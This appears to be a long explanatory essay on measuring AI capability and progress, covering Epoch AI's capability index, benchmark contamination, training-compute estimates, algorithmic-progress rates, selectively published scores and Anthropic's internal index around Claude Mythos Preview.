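The main test could assess only three anchors, because nearly every model in the data came out after the other seven. It flagged all three, but the flag for OTIS Mock AIME looks fragile because that benchmark showed no clear difference until Zhu controlled for saturation. The calendar-year test could assess nine anchors and flagged six. Each of the six had a p-value of about 0.001 or less, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Together, the two tests flagged every anchor except MATH Level 5.

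Contamination could explain the flags, but so could other things. Developers reported most of the scores for five of the six anchors in the calendar-year list, and for none of the three that passed. They may have changed their prompts or which models they report on over the years, but that can't explain the flag on GPQA Diamond, which Epoch ran itself. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think the source of a score matters. Across more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, the contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. That 9% also includes differences in training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reporting habits.

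The flags are also hard to interpret because the test compares each anchor with capabilities estimated largely from the anchors themselves. If most anchors had leaked, newer models' estimated capabilities would be too high, and a benchmark that hadn't leaked would look unusually hard for those models. The test can therefore show that the anchors give inconsistent results for newer models, but not which anchors are right.

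Epoch's current index includes all six benchmarks on the calendar-year list. It fits them jointly with 53 others, which reduces their influence, but any flaw the six share still affects the scale.

### The same ranking with different distances

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six anchors. The ranking of the 496 models that both versions could price stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order), but the estimated fall in AI prices became much smaller. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the estimated price of a given level of capability fell by about 59% a year (0.89 in logs) with all ten anchors and about 32% a year (0.38 in logs) without the six.

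For example, suppose two models are on sale in January and a third comes out in July. All three models have the same order on two capability scales.

| | Price | Capability on scale A | Capability on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap January model | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| July model | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expensive January model | $4 | 2 | 4 |

On scale A, January's sellers charged four times as much for two more points, so each point doubled the price. A model as good as July's would have cost $2 in January and cost $1 in July, a fall of 50%. On scale B, the same fourfold price difference covers four points, so each point multiplied the price by only 1.41. The July model would have cost $1.41 in January, so the fall is 29%. The scales differ only in how far ahead the expensive model is, which a rank correlation can't measure.

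Much the same thing happened in Zhu's data.

| | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in average list price (log) | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Rise in average capability over the 18 months (standard deviations) | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Extra log price for one more standard deviation of capability (median) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Yearly change in price at constant capability (log) | −0.89 | −0.38 |

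Models on sale became more capable by about the same amount in both versions, and their list prices were identical. But dropping the six anchors halved the price difference associated with a given difference in capability among models on sale at the same time, which also halved the estimated value of the improvement.

These results treat each capability estimate as exact. Zhu's pre-registered method draws twenty plausible capabilities for each model and combines the results. Removing the anchors lowers its estimate from 0.51 to 0.34, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so this doesn't establish that removing them matters. However, the method draws capabilities without using prices, which weakens the measured relationship between capability and price. A third method pulls uncertain capabilities towards the average of models that entered the market in the same month.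 Its estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.35, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. On balance, the price estimate probably depends heavily on the six anchors.

The lower figure isn't necessarily right. Zhu chose the six anchors using the same audit, so the change in the price index can't confirm that they are contaminated. The main test also flagged three of the four remaining anchors.

### Whether ten points always mean the same

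A price index depends on the distances between scores, and so do many claims about AI progress. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Calling the first rate more than twice as fast assumes that a point near 150 represents the same gain in capability as a point near 125.

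Equal gains on Epoch's scale multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. For a ten-point gain, the factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The same gain can raise the percentage score by very different amounts.

| Gain in capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Change in odds | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | 2.6% to 5.6% | × 2.2 | 3 |
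| 140 to 150 | 39% to 59% | × 2.2 | 20 |

The exponential version of the scale fits the scores equally well, so the scores give no reason to treat odds as the correct way to count. Few if any benchmarks measure well at both 105 and 145, so the claim that the two steps are equal also depends on every benchmark in a chain following the same shape of curve.

People don't need a natural unit if they can translate points into expected scores on named tasks. Epoch AI does this for GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, and the actual scores in its data illustrate what points mean. LLaMA-13B, at 100.6, scored 21% on GSM8K, and Gemma 7B, at 111.2, scored 46%. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning, at 140.6, scored 69% on OTIS Mock AIME and 7% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 at medium effort, at 150.0, scored 87% and 25%. Someone who wants help with contest problems can see how much difference those last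 9.4 points make. A model's expected scores also stay the same however the scale is stretched.

The link between ECI and benchmark scores is less reliable for individual models. Three models in the same data have ECIs within a few hundredths of 138.6 but different scores on OTIS Mock AIME: Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning scored 40%, o3-mini at medium effort scored 64%, and the April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%. Epoch's published intervals describe the average score at a given ECI, and Epoch notes that individual models can fall outside them.

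The translation also cannot show whether going from 21% to 46% on grade-school problems is as large an advance as going from 7% to 25% on expert ones. A buyer could judge that for a particular job, but someone calculating a general rate of progress or a price per unit of capability has no single job to refer to. The distances between scores matter most in those general calculations.

Ho and colleagues instead tried converting capability into working time. They found a close relationship between their estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a ten-point gain would take a model from 15-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, or from 8-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks. Hours have a natural unit and a true zero, but steady gains in ECI correspond to ever larger gains in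 hours. METR's results are also among the benchmarks in the current ECI, which makes them less useful as an independent check on it.

Reporting progress in months is safer than reporting it in points on a capability scale. The number of months between the first model expected to score 50% on one named benchmark and the first expected to score 50% on a harder one stays the same however the scale is stretched. This is a narrower claim than "14 points a year", but it needs no assumption about how much capability a point represents.

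### What prices do for GDP

National statisticians also link old measurements to new ones. They change base years, convert 1990 dollars into 2011 dollars and bring new products into the accounts. They can use market prices to do this, which AI evaluators lack. When a new product goes on sale beside an old one, buyers can compare the two prices on the same day. The overlap serves the same purpose as an anchor benchmark, and the two prices also provide an exchange rate between the products.

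Even with prices, a change of base year can greatly change the level of GDP, as it did in Nigeria, and official price indices can miss improvements in quality. Zhu cites work by Byrne and colleagues on microprocessors, whose official index followed the listed prices of existing chips and so understated how fast the price of computing power was falling. AI has the same problem, since the prices of existing models fell by only 0.07 a year in logs while better models arrived at similar prices. Comparisons across several centuries are harder still, because much of what people buy today wasn't for sale in 1700. Even so, a 10% rise in real GDP at a given set of prices means 10% more output valued at those prices, whether the country is rich or poor.

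There is no market exchange rate between points on GSM8K and points on FrontierMath. The closest substitute is the price of a more capable model, but list prices also reflect subsidies and competition, and any unit based on them would still be subject to the uncertainty about the anchors. For example, with all ten of Zhu's anchors, the extra log price for one standard deviation of capability fell from 1.24 to 0.63 between the earliest and latest 13-month periods. With six of those anchors removed, it rose from 0.27 to 0.49.

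## Using training-compute estimates

Unlike capability, training compute has a natural unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so an index could use compute to help estimate capability where benchmark scores are sparse. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the compute figures are and how consistently capability rises with compute.

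### Estimating the compute in a training run

Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. Epoch prefers to count the operations from the size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the data × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on one pass through 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

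The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI said that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch assumed a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

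Each entry in Epoch's database has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. The table converts these intervals into ECI points, using two estimates of how much capability rises with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope equivalent to 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope from Meta's Llama models that converts to about 9 points.

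| Epoch's label | 90% interval for compute | At 9 points per tenfold increase | At 15 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | ± 4 points | ± 7 points |
| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | ± 9 points | ± 15 points |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 either way | ± 14 points | ± 22 points |

Even the best label gives a much less precise estimate than a good set of scores. Epoch's September 2026 interval for o3, from benchmark scores alone, was less than two points either side. The labels overstate some of the errors, because each describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size. GPT-4 is labelled "speculative" because Epoch's estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The labels' intervals date from June 2024, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists no revision to the documentation after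 July 2025.

### Frontier models without a figure

Nobody seems to know what share of recent frontier models has a compute estimate, and Epoch's documentation on estimation doesn't give a figure. Epoch's database labels some models "frontier", which Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines as being in the top ten by training compute at release. Models without a compute figure can't get this label, so the labelled models can't be used to work out how many frontier models lack an estimate.

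Indirect evidence suggests that coverage is getting worse. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026, Chapter 1* (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Those are the inputs to both formulas. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026, Chapter 3* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the major gaps. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

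In September 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the record would have risen more than sixfold in those 14 months. Developers may have stopped doing larger runs, but it seems more likely that outsiders can no longer measure them. Either way, compute figures are least available for the newest leading models, where they would be most useful for an index of the frontier.

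### Three places to put compute

A statistical model can treat compute as one more indicator of capability, alongside the benchmark scores:

log of compute = offset + slope × capability + error

It can instead use compute to set each model's prior, which the scores then update:

capability before any scores = constant + slope × log of compute + scatter

Or it can estimate capability from scores alone and bring in compute only afterwards, to study how the two are related:

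capability from scores = slope × log of compute + algorithmic quality

Epoch AI's index takes the last course and assumes nothing about compute.

If the numbers in the first two equations are already known, and the prior in the first is flat, both give the same estimate for any one AI model. The estimates differ when the fit also has to estimate those numbers. An indicator helps define the latent trait, so a compute column that closely followed the popular benchmarks would shift the trait towards the size of the training run. A predictor only supplies a starting guess, which good scores can outweigh.

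Training compute is a poor indicator of capability because it helps cause capability but doesn't test it. Developers use the compute before a model exists, and they can use it badly. Suppose Ana studied for 20 hours before her maths exam and Ben studied for ten. If the examiner lost both papers, she would reasonably guess that Ana did better. But if both students gave equally good answers, she wouldn't give Ana a higher mark for the extra hours.

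Historical statistics offers a precedent for the second equation but not for the first. Fariss and colleagues use no series that measures an input, such as the number of factories, which would help predict a country's output without measuring it. But their model links each year's GDP to the previous year's, and this link acts as a prior, as in the second equation, and supplies the estimates for years with no figures. Compute could do the same for AI models with few benchmark scores if it were as reliable a guide to capability as a country's GDP in 1700 is to its GDP in 1701.

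### Why the relation keeps moving

Training compute is not a very dependable guide to capability. GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*). Yet Ho and colleagues' estimates put GPT-5 at high effort about 13 ECI points ahead, so a prior based on compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above it.

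Such shifts happen partly because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the original, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Distilled models look remarkably efficient because compute figures usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

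Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked, makes total training compute harder to record. Epoch lists fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) in a separate column from the main total. Whether a reinforcement-learning stage counts towards the total can therefore depend on how the developer describes it, and few developers publish how much compute that stage used.

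Benchmark scores also depend on how much compute a model uses when it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on OTIS Mock AIME more than doubled when it could reason for longer, with no change in its training compute. A compute prior fitted to models from 2023, which had no setting for longer reasoning, would not account for this gain.

### How much the prior contributes

The worked example with WeirdML and ARC-AGI scores shows when a compute prior matters. From the two scores, the model's estimated capability was 146.9, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Now suppose that its training compute predicts a capability of 152, with a standard deviation of 5. As before, each source's weight is one divided by its variance:

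two benchmarks: 1 / 2.0² = 0.25

compute: 1 / 5² = 0.04

The scores have 86% of the weight, so the estimate moves only to 147.6. A second model also scored 60% on WeirdML but has no ARC-AGI score. Its estimate from the WeirdML score alone is 150.5, with a standard deviation of 5.6. This estimate has a weight of 0.032, which is less than the weight on compute.

| Evidence from scores | Estimate without compute | Estimate with compute | Compute's share of the weight |
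|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML and ARC-AGI | 146.9 (standard deviation 2.0) | 147.6 (1.9) | 14% |
| WeirdML only | 150.5 (5.6) | 151.3 (3.7) | 56% |
| None | No estimate | 152.0 (5.0) | 100% |

In the middle row, the estimate hardly moves because the score and the compute happen to agree, but the 90% interval shrinks from 141.2–159.7 to 145.2–157.5. More than half of the information now comes from an assumption about how compute turns into capability, but a reader would think the model had been measured much better.

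If that assumption is wrong, the estimate for the thinly tested model is affected most. An unnoticed tenfold error in the compute figure would shift the prediction by 9 to 15 points, which would move the well-tested model's estimate by one or two points and the thinly tested model's by five to eight.

The standard deviation of 5 is also too small. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a "speculative" compute figure has a standard deviation of about 13.6 points, before any allowance for differences in algorithms. Using 13.6 instead of 5 would give compute only 15% of the weight for the model with one score. A compute prior with realistic uncertainty would therefore add little for frontier models with undisclosed compute. It could be more useful for small open models, whose developers often publish their size and data, and which Epoch's four-score rule tends to exclude.

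### Assuming the answer

A compute prior also makes a capability index unreliable for one of its main uses, measuring algorithmic progress, which is the yearly reduction in the compute developers need to reach the same capability. Suppose the true reduction is sixfold a year, but the index sets every model's prior using a fixed relation between compute and capability that ignores release date. Two models with equal compute then get the same prior, even if the second came out a year later and is much better. The prior pulls their estimates together, so the index shows less than a sixfold reduction.

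| Evidence for each model | Compute's share of the weight | Yearly reduction in compute that the index would show |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML and ARC-AGI | 14% | 4.7-fold |
| WeirdML only | 56% | 2.2-fold |
| No scores | 100% | None |

Adding a date to the prior doesn't solve this. If the builders assume a threefold reduction a year, models without scores will show exactly that reduction, and models with few scores will lean towards it. A single fit could estimate the rate along with the capabilities. But the evidence for the rate would still come only from well-tested models with known compute, and anyone who later plotted the published index against compute would be partly rediscovering the builders' equation.

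Compute records can also cause benchmark scores to be counted twice. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores by fitting a curve to models with known compute and reading off how much compute would produce those scores. Epoch AI warns that analyses of benchmarks and compute should exclude these estimates, and its database has a field for filtering them out. Without the filter, a model's WeirdML score could enter the fit both directly and through the compute estimate, which would lower the standard deviation in the example from 5.6 to 4.0 without any new evidence.

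### Measuring algorithmic progress from the index

Because Ho and colleagues kept compute out of their fit, they could use the results to estimate algorithmic progress. They wrote the relation as

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability from its scores, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Since newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, a line through all models would credit compute with some of what the algorithms did. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

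In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed "observational scaling laws", which use published models instead of expensive new training runs. They summarised benchmark scores as a few underlying capabilities and found that, within a model family, these rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues built their capability scale without assuming such a relation and introduced it only at this later step.

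Three model families had enough data, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Across the three families, this factor ranged from 1 to 50.

The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for more recent progress, using Epoch's rate of 14 ECI points a year for the frontier and assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year. At 9.9 points per tenfold increase, for example, 14 points would take 26 times as much compute. Developers supplied five times as much, leaving a factor of 5.3 to come from better algorithms.

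| Source of the slope | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | Ho and colleagues' yearly reduction (95% interval) | Same calculation for recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 6.6 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 27-fold |
| LLaMA | 9.9 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 5.3-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 11.0 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 3.8-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 15.0 | – | 1.7-fold |

Algorithmic progress is estimated by subtracting the contribution of compute from the total gain in capability, much as economists measure productivity by the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Anything the compute figures omit is therefore counted as algorithmic progress. The estimate also depends greatly on the slope relating capability to compute, and twelve Llama models are limited evidence for that slope. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong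 reason to exclude it.

Their other methods gave equally scattered results. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure, which they expected to understate progress, gave a 2.7-fold reduction a year. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40. Looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold. Pairs of models released close together can easily distort this last estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

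### Disputes over the rate

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued that progress is much faster, at least for developers matching a capability that someone else has already reached. For each of several capability levels, Scher took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 57-fold in a weighted average, but estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

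Rohin Shah, a co-author of Ho's, objected that two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah's other objections are stronger: newer models have more training aimed at benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. Scher's own overall estimate was 20-fold, lower than the headline figure, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

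Another objection is that some developers may have better algorithms than others. An earlier paper by Ho and others, from 2024, put the reduction in required compute at threefold a year in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to the Epoch post on drivers of progress, Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the fit attributes the gains from their methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. The estimate is too high if developers short of compute find better methods to make up for it.

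Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue against a single rate of algorithmic progress in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with old and new methods and found that the advantage of the new ones grew with scale. Switching from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the equation above, better algorithms therefore raise k as well as b. Much of the progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas may instead come from a couple of old ones that save more compute as training runs get larger. However, their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and they extrapolated to 10²³, so the size of the effect at the frontier is a guess.

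Recent work still uses very different estimates of the yearly reduction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that a pretraining estimate of about 2.7-fold a year agrees with a price-based estimate of 3.2-fold on GPQA Diamond. *The Closing Window* (2026), on government control of advanced AI, cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Ho's best guess for all of training, in the same Epoch post, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The evidence for a reduction of several times a year is fairly good, because quite different methods repeatedly give estimates of that size, but no single figure is very reliable.

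That uncertainty also limits how useful compute is as a prior. Anyone who fitted the relation between compute and capability to last year's models would have to update it using an assumed rate of progress. Assuming a tenfold rate instead of a threefold one raises every prediction by 5 to 8 ECI points in one year, an increase at least as large as the standard deviation of 5 in the worked example.

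## Scores and models that developers do not disclose

An empty cell in a score table may mean that nobody ran the model on that benchmark. It may also mean that the developer ran it, disliked the result and left it out, and outsiders usually can't tell which. A model that a company uses internally and hasn't announced doesn't even have an empty cell, because the table has no row for it. (Undisclosed compute is a separate problem, since the ECI doesn't use compute figures.)

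### Untested scores, unpublished scores and unreleased models

Suppose a released model has a true capability of 150. Four benchmarks individually imply capabilities of 146, 149, 151 and 154, each with a typical error of four points. If the benchmarks count equally, the estimate is the average of these figures, 150. The same company also has an unreleased model with a capability of 160.

| What happened | Capabilities implied by the public scores | Estimate | 90% interval |
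|---|---|---|---|
| Testers ran all four benchmarks and published everything | 146, 149, 151, 154 | 150.0 | 146.7 to 153.3 |
| Testers happened to run only two | 146, 151 | 148.5 | 143.8 to 153.2 |
| The developer ran all four and published the best two | 151, 154 | 152.5 | 147.8 to 157.2 |
| The company kept the stronger model to itself | None | None | None |

The benchmarks left untested in the second row introduce little bias. This pair gives an estimate that is too low, but another pair would give one that is too high, and the six possible pairs average exactly 150. The interval is wider because there are fewer scores. The errors balance out only if the choice of benchmarks is unrelated to the model's strengths. If testers run a coding model mostly on coding benchmarks, the estimate will be too high even if nobody has withheld a score.

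Leaving out the worst scores raises the estimate every time. If a developer always publishes the best two of four scores, the estimates are 2.7 points too high on average, and the 90% intervals contain the true value only about 80% of the time. When a developer publishes more scores selected in the same way, the intervals contain the true value less often. With the best ten of 20, the estimate is about 3.1 points too high, but the interval extends only 2.1 points either side, so it contains the true value about one time in six.

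If every developer inflated its models' scores on a benchmark by the same amount, the fit would underestimate the benchmark's difficulty but still estimate the models' capabilities about correctly. Capability estimates are distorted when the inflation differs, for example between a developer that publishes all its results and one that doesn't, or between a model with mostly independent scores and one whose scores come mostly from its developer.

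More public testing does not help estimate the capability of the unreleased model. The interval in the first row may be accurate for the released model, and running that model on a hundred more benchmarks would narrow the interval around 150. But if someone used that interval as a range for the best AI in existence, their error, measured in standard errors, would grow as the interval narrowed.

Academic papers supply fewer of the missing scores for frontier models than their number suggests. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the 12,668 that could be placed on the ECI scale, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model publicly available at the time of testing. Most papers don't give the test date, so the study estimated it. Among the 746 that do give it and whose models have an ECI, the median gap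 was only 3.5 points, though researchers who record dates may also choose models more carefully. Only 21% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Without that information, it's unclear which row a score belongs in when a table separates the settings.

### Missing not at random

Statisticians describe the difference between harmless and harmful gaps with a probability. Let R be the record of which cells contain a published score. Scores are missing at random if

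P(R | published scores, hidden scores) = P(R | published scores)

Scores are missing at random if, once the published scores are known, the hidden scores do not affect which ones are missing. This holds when a tester skips a hard benchmark because the model failed an easier one, and publishes that failure. Scores are missing not at random if the hidden scores still affect which ones are missing, as they do when a developer looks at a result before deciding whether to publish it.

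The likelihood of everything an outsider can see includes the pattern of gaps as well as the scores:

P(published scores, R | θ) = ∫ P(published scores, hidden scores | θ) × P(R | published scores, hidden scores) d(hidden scores)

Here θ stands for all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, and the integral sums over the possible values of the hidden scores. If scores are missing at random, the last factor doesn't depend on the hidden scores and can move outside the integral. That leaves P(published scores | θ) × P(R | published scores). The second factor doesn't contain θ, so dropping it doesn't change the fit.

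A standard fit ignores whether a score was disclosed. Epoch AI, for example, uses only the observed scores, and its likelihood has no term for whether a score appears. This is correct only if scores are missing at random, which can't be determined from the fit itself.

Suppose a developer runs every model on WeirdML and publishes only scores above 60%. A new model's WeirdML cell is empty, and its capability is equally likely to be 140 or 155 before the empty cell is taken into account. With a noise level of 0.10, a model at 140 would score below 60% about 98% of the time, and a model at 155 about 20% of the time. The empty cell therefore raises the probability of 140 from 50% to about 83%. A standard fit would leave it at 50% because it ignores empty cells.

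Strong models tend to have more scores, so the number of scores is a clue to capability. Ignoring it wastes information but doesn't bias the estimates, as long as nobody chooses which scores to publish based on the results.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy for undisclosed scores is for someone other than the developer to run the tests. Epoch AI accepts that relying on developers' reports alone could bias the index, since developers may publish only their best results, so it runs models itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. It argues that these leaderboards reduce the effect of cherry-picking because they report results regardless of outcome.

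Outside testing is a good answer to undisclosed scores for most of the index, since developers' reports mainly cover its older benchmarks. It works only if the tester chooses benchmarks without knowing the results and can get access to the model. It also doesn't help if a developer has trained for the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail proprietary ones.

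Another remedy is to give developers' scores their own error term. In the example above, suppose the score that implies 149 comes from an outside tester and the scores that imply 151 and 154 come from the developer. A plain average gives 151.3. Doubling the typical error of the developer's scores to eight points cuts the weight of each to a quarter of the outside score's, and the estimate falls to 150.2. But if the developer's two scores are the only ones, the estimate stays at 152.5 and the interval widens to 143.2–161.8.

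To remove the bias, the error term also needs an offset for the average amount by which developers inflate their scores. A statistician could estimate it from cases where a developer and an outsider ran the same model on the same benchmark. Epoch made this comparison on GPQA Diamond and found developers' scores only about one percentage point higher on average. The method assumes that developers inflate scores no more on benchmarks that outsiders don't run. That is doubtful, because developers have more reason to be careful where others can check.

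The offset is also impossible to estimate for a benchmark if every score on it comes from a developer, because inflated scores and an easier benchmark would have the same effect on the fit. Epoch AI lists each benchmark under a single type of source, so this problem would affect all 14 developer-reported benchmarks. Zhu's table would suit the method better because it mixes sources within a benchmark.

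A third approach is to model the decision to publish. Suppose that developers publish 90% of the scores that are better than expected for the model's capability and 30% of those that are worse. With the same typical error of four points, the published scores will be 1.6 points too high on average, and the fit can subtract that. But the correction depends on the assumed 30%. If the true figure is 60%, the correction should be 0.6 points, and if it is 10%, 2.6 points.

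Published scores alone give little indication of how many bad results developers have withheld. Withheld results show up only as a shortage of worse-than-expected scores, and a fit can detect that shortage only by assuming a distribution for the full set, usually a bell curve. Outsiders could provide better evidence by later running the benchmarks for which a developer reported no score. If the new scores fall below what the model's other independent scores predict, the developer was probably hiding bad results, but if they match the prediction, most of the scores were missing for other reasons.

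Readers can put bounds on a model's capability without guessing at the developer's disclosure habits. Suppose they know that the developer ran four benchmarks and published two, implying capabilities of 151 and 154. They might assume that each hidden score implies a capability between 140 and 151. The average of all four then lies between about 146 and 152, before any allowance for random error. This range contains the true value of 150, but it depends on knowing how many tests the developer ran and on the assumed floor of 140. Without a floor, the range would have no lower limit, because a hidden score near zero is consistent with any capability far enough below the benchmark's difficulty.

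More independent runs are the best use of effort for the current ECI, because the other methods need assumptions about developers that only independent runs could check.

### Anthropic's internal index

Developers have far more scores than they publish, and at least one combines these into its own index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety and capability report dated 7 April, describes a modified version of the ECI called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic reported on the AECI again in the system card for Claude Opus 5.

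AECI values aren't comparable with public ECI values, partly because most of the benchmarks are different. Anthropic also warns that only a few models and benchmarks connect its internal scores to the external ones. A competitor's position relative to a Claude model on the AECI scale is therefore less certain than one would expect from the number of benchmarks.

Anthropic found that most of its hundreds of benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its error bars are large. The company calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that covers 95% of the results. The bars are probably still too narrow, because the refits share most of their benchmarks and so vary less than they would with fresh sets. For a simple average, this method gives bars half as wide as they should be unless they are scaled up, and Anthropic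 doesn't describe scaling them.

Anthropic uses the AECI mainly to detect acceleration. It fits one line to its earlier frontier models and another to its recent ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models is used as the breakpoint. Shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a ratio of slopes, so outsiders can interpret the ratio even though they can't interpret the AECI values. The ratio does depend on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic names as its greatest uncertainty. The company used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledges that this is also a selection.

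An internal index of this kind could solve the problem of unpublished scores, because the company has all of them. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's choice of benchmarks, and they couldn't refit the index to see how a different choice would change the results.

### Six weeks of Mythos Preview

According to the same system card, Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. The public learned the model's results six weeks later, when Anthropic published the card. Even then, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Epoch had tested it before release.

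An index built from public scores in March 2026 would have missed Mythos Preview. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the public frontier gains only 1.6 points in six weeks, but Mythos Preview's gains were above Anthropic's earlier trend. On a cybersecurity version of the ECI, Epoch placed the version that partners received about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Epoch separately lists an early internal checkpoint, which was much weaker. The model that staff had in February was therefore probably less capable than the one in the April card, and the true gap in March lay somewhere in between.

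The capability of the best existing model can also be bounded. It is at least that of the best released model. An upper limit requires an assumption about how far ahead companies' internal models are. If the lead is at most six months and progress follows the public trend, the true frontier is at most seven points above the public one. A sudden jump like the one seen with Mythos Preview would exceed that limit, so a careful estimate would have to allow for jumps, which would make the range much wider.

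Giving outside evaluators access provides better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public data, which included benchmark scores for internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

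Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos, and that the internal models rule this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The change is small compared with METR's interval, so the internal scores make continued acceleration more likely but do not establish it.

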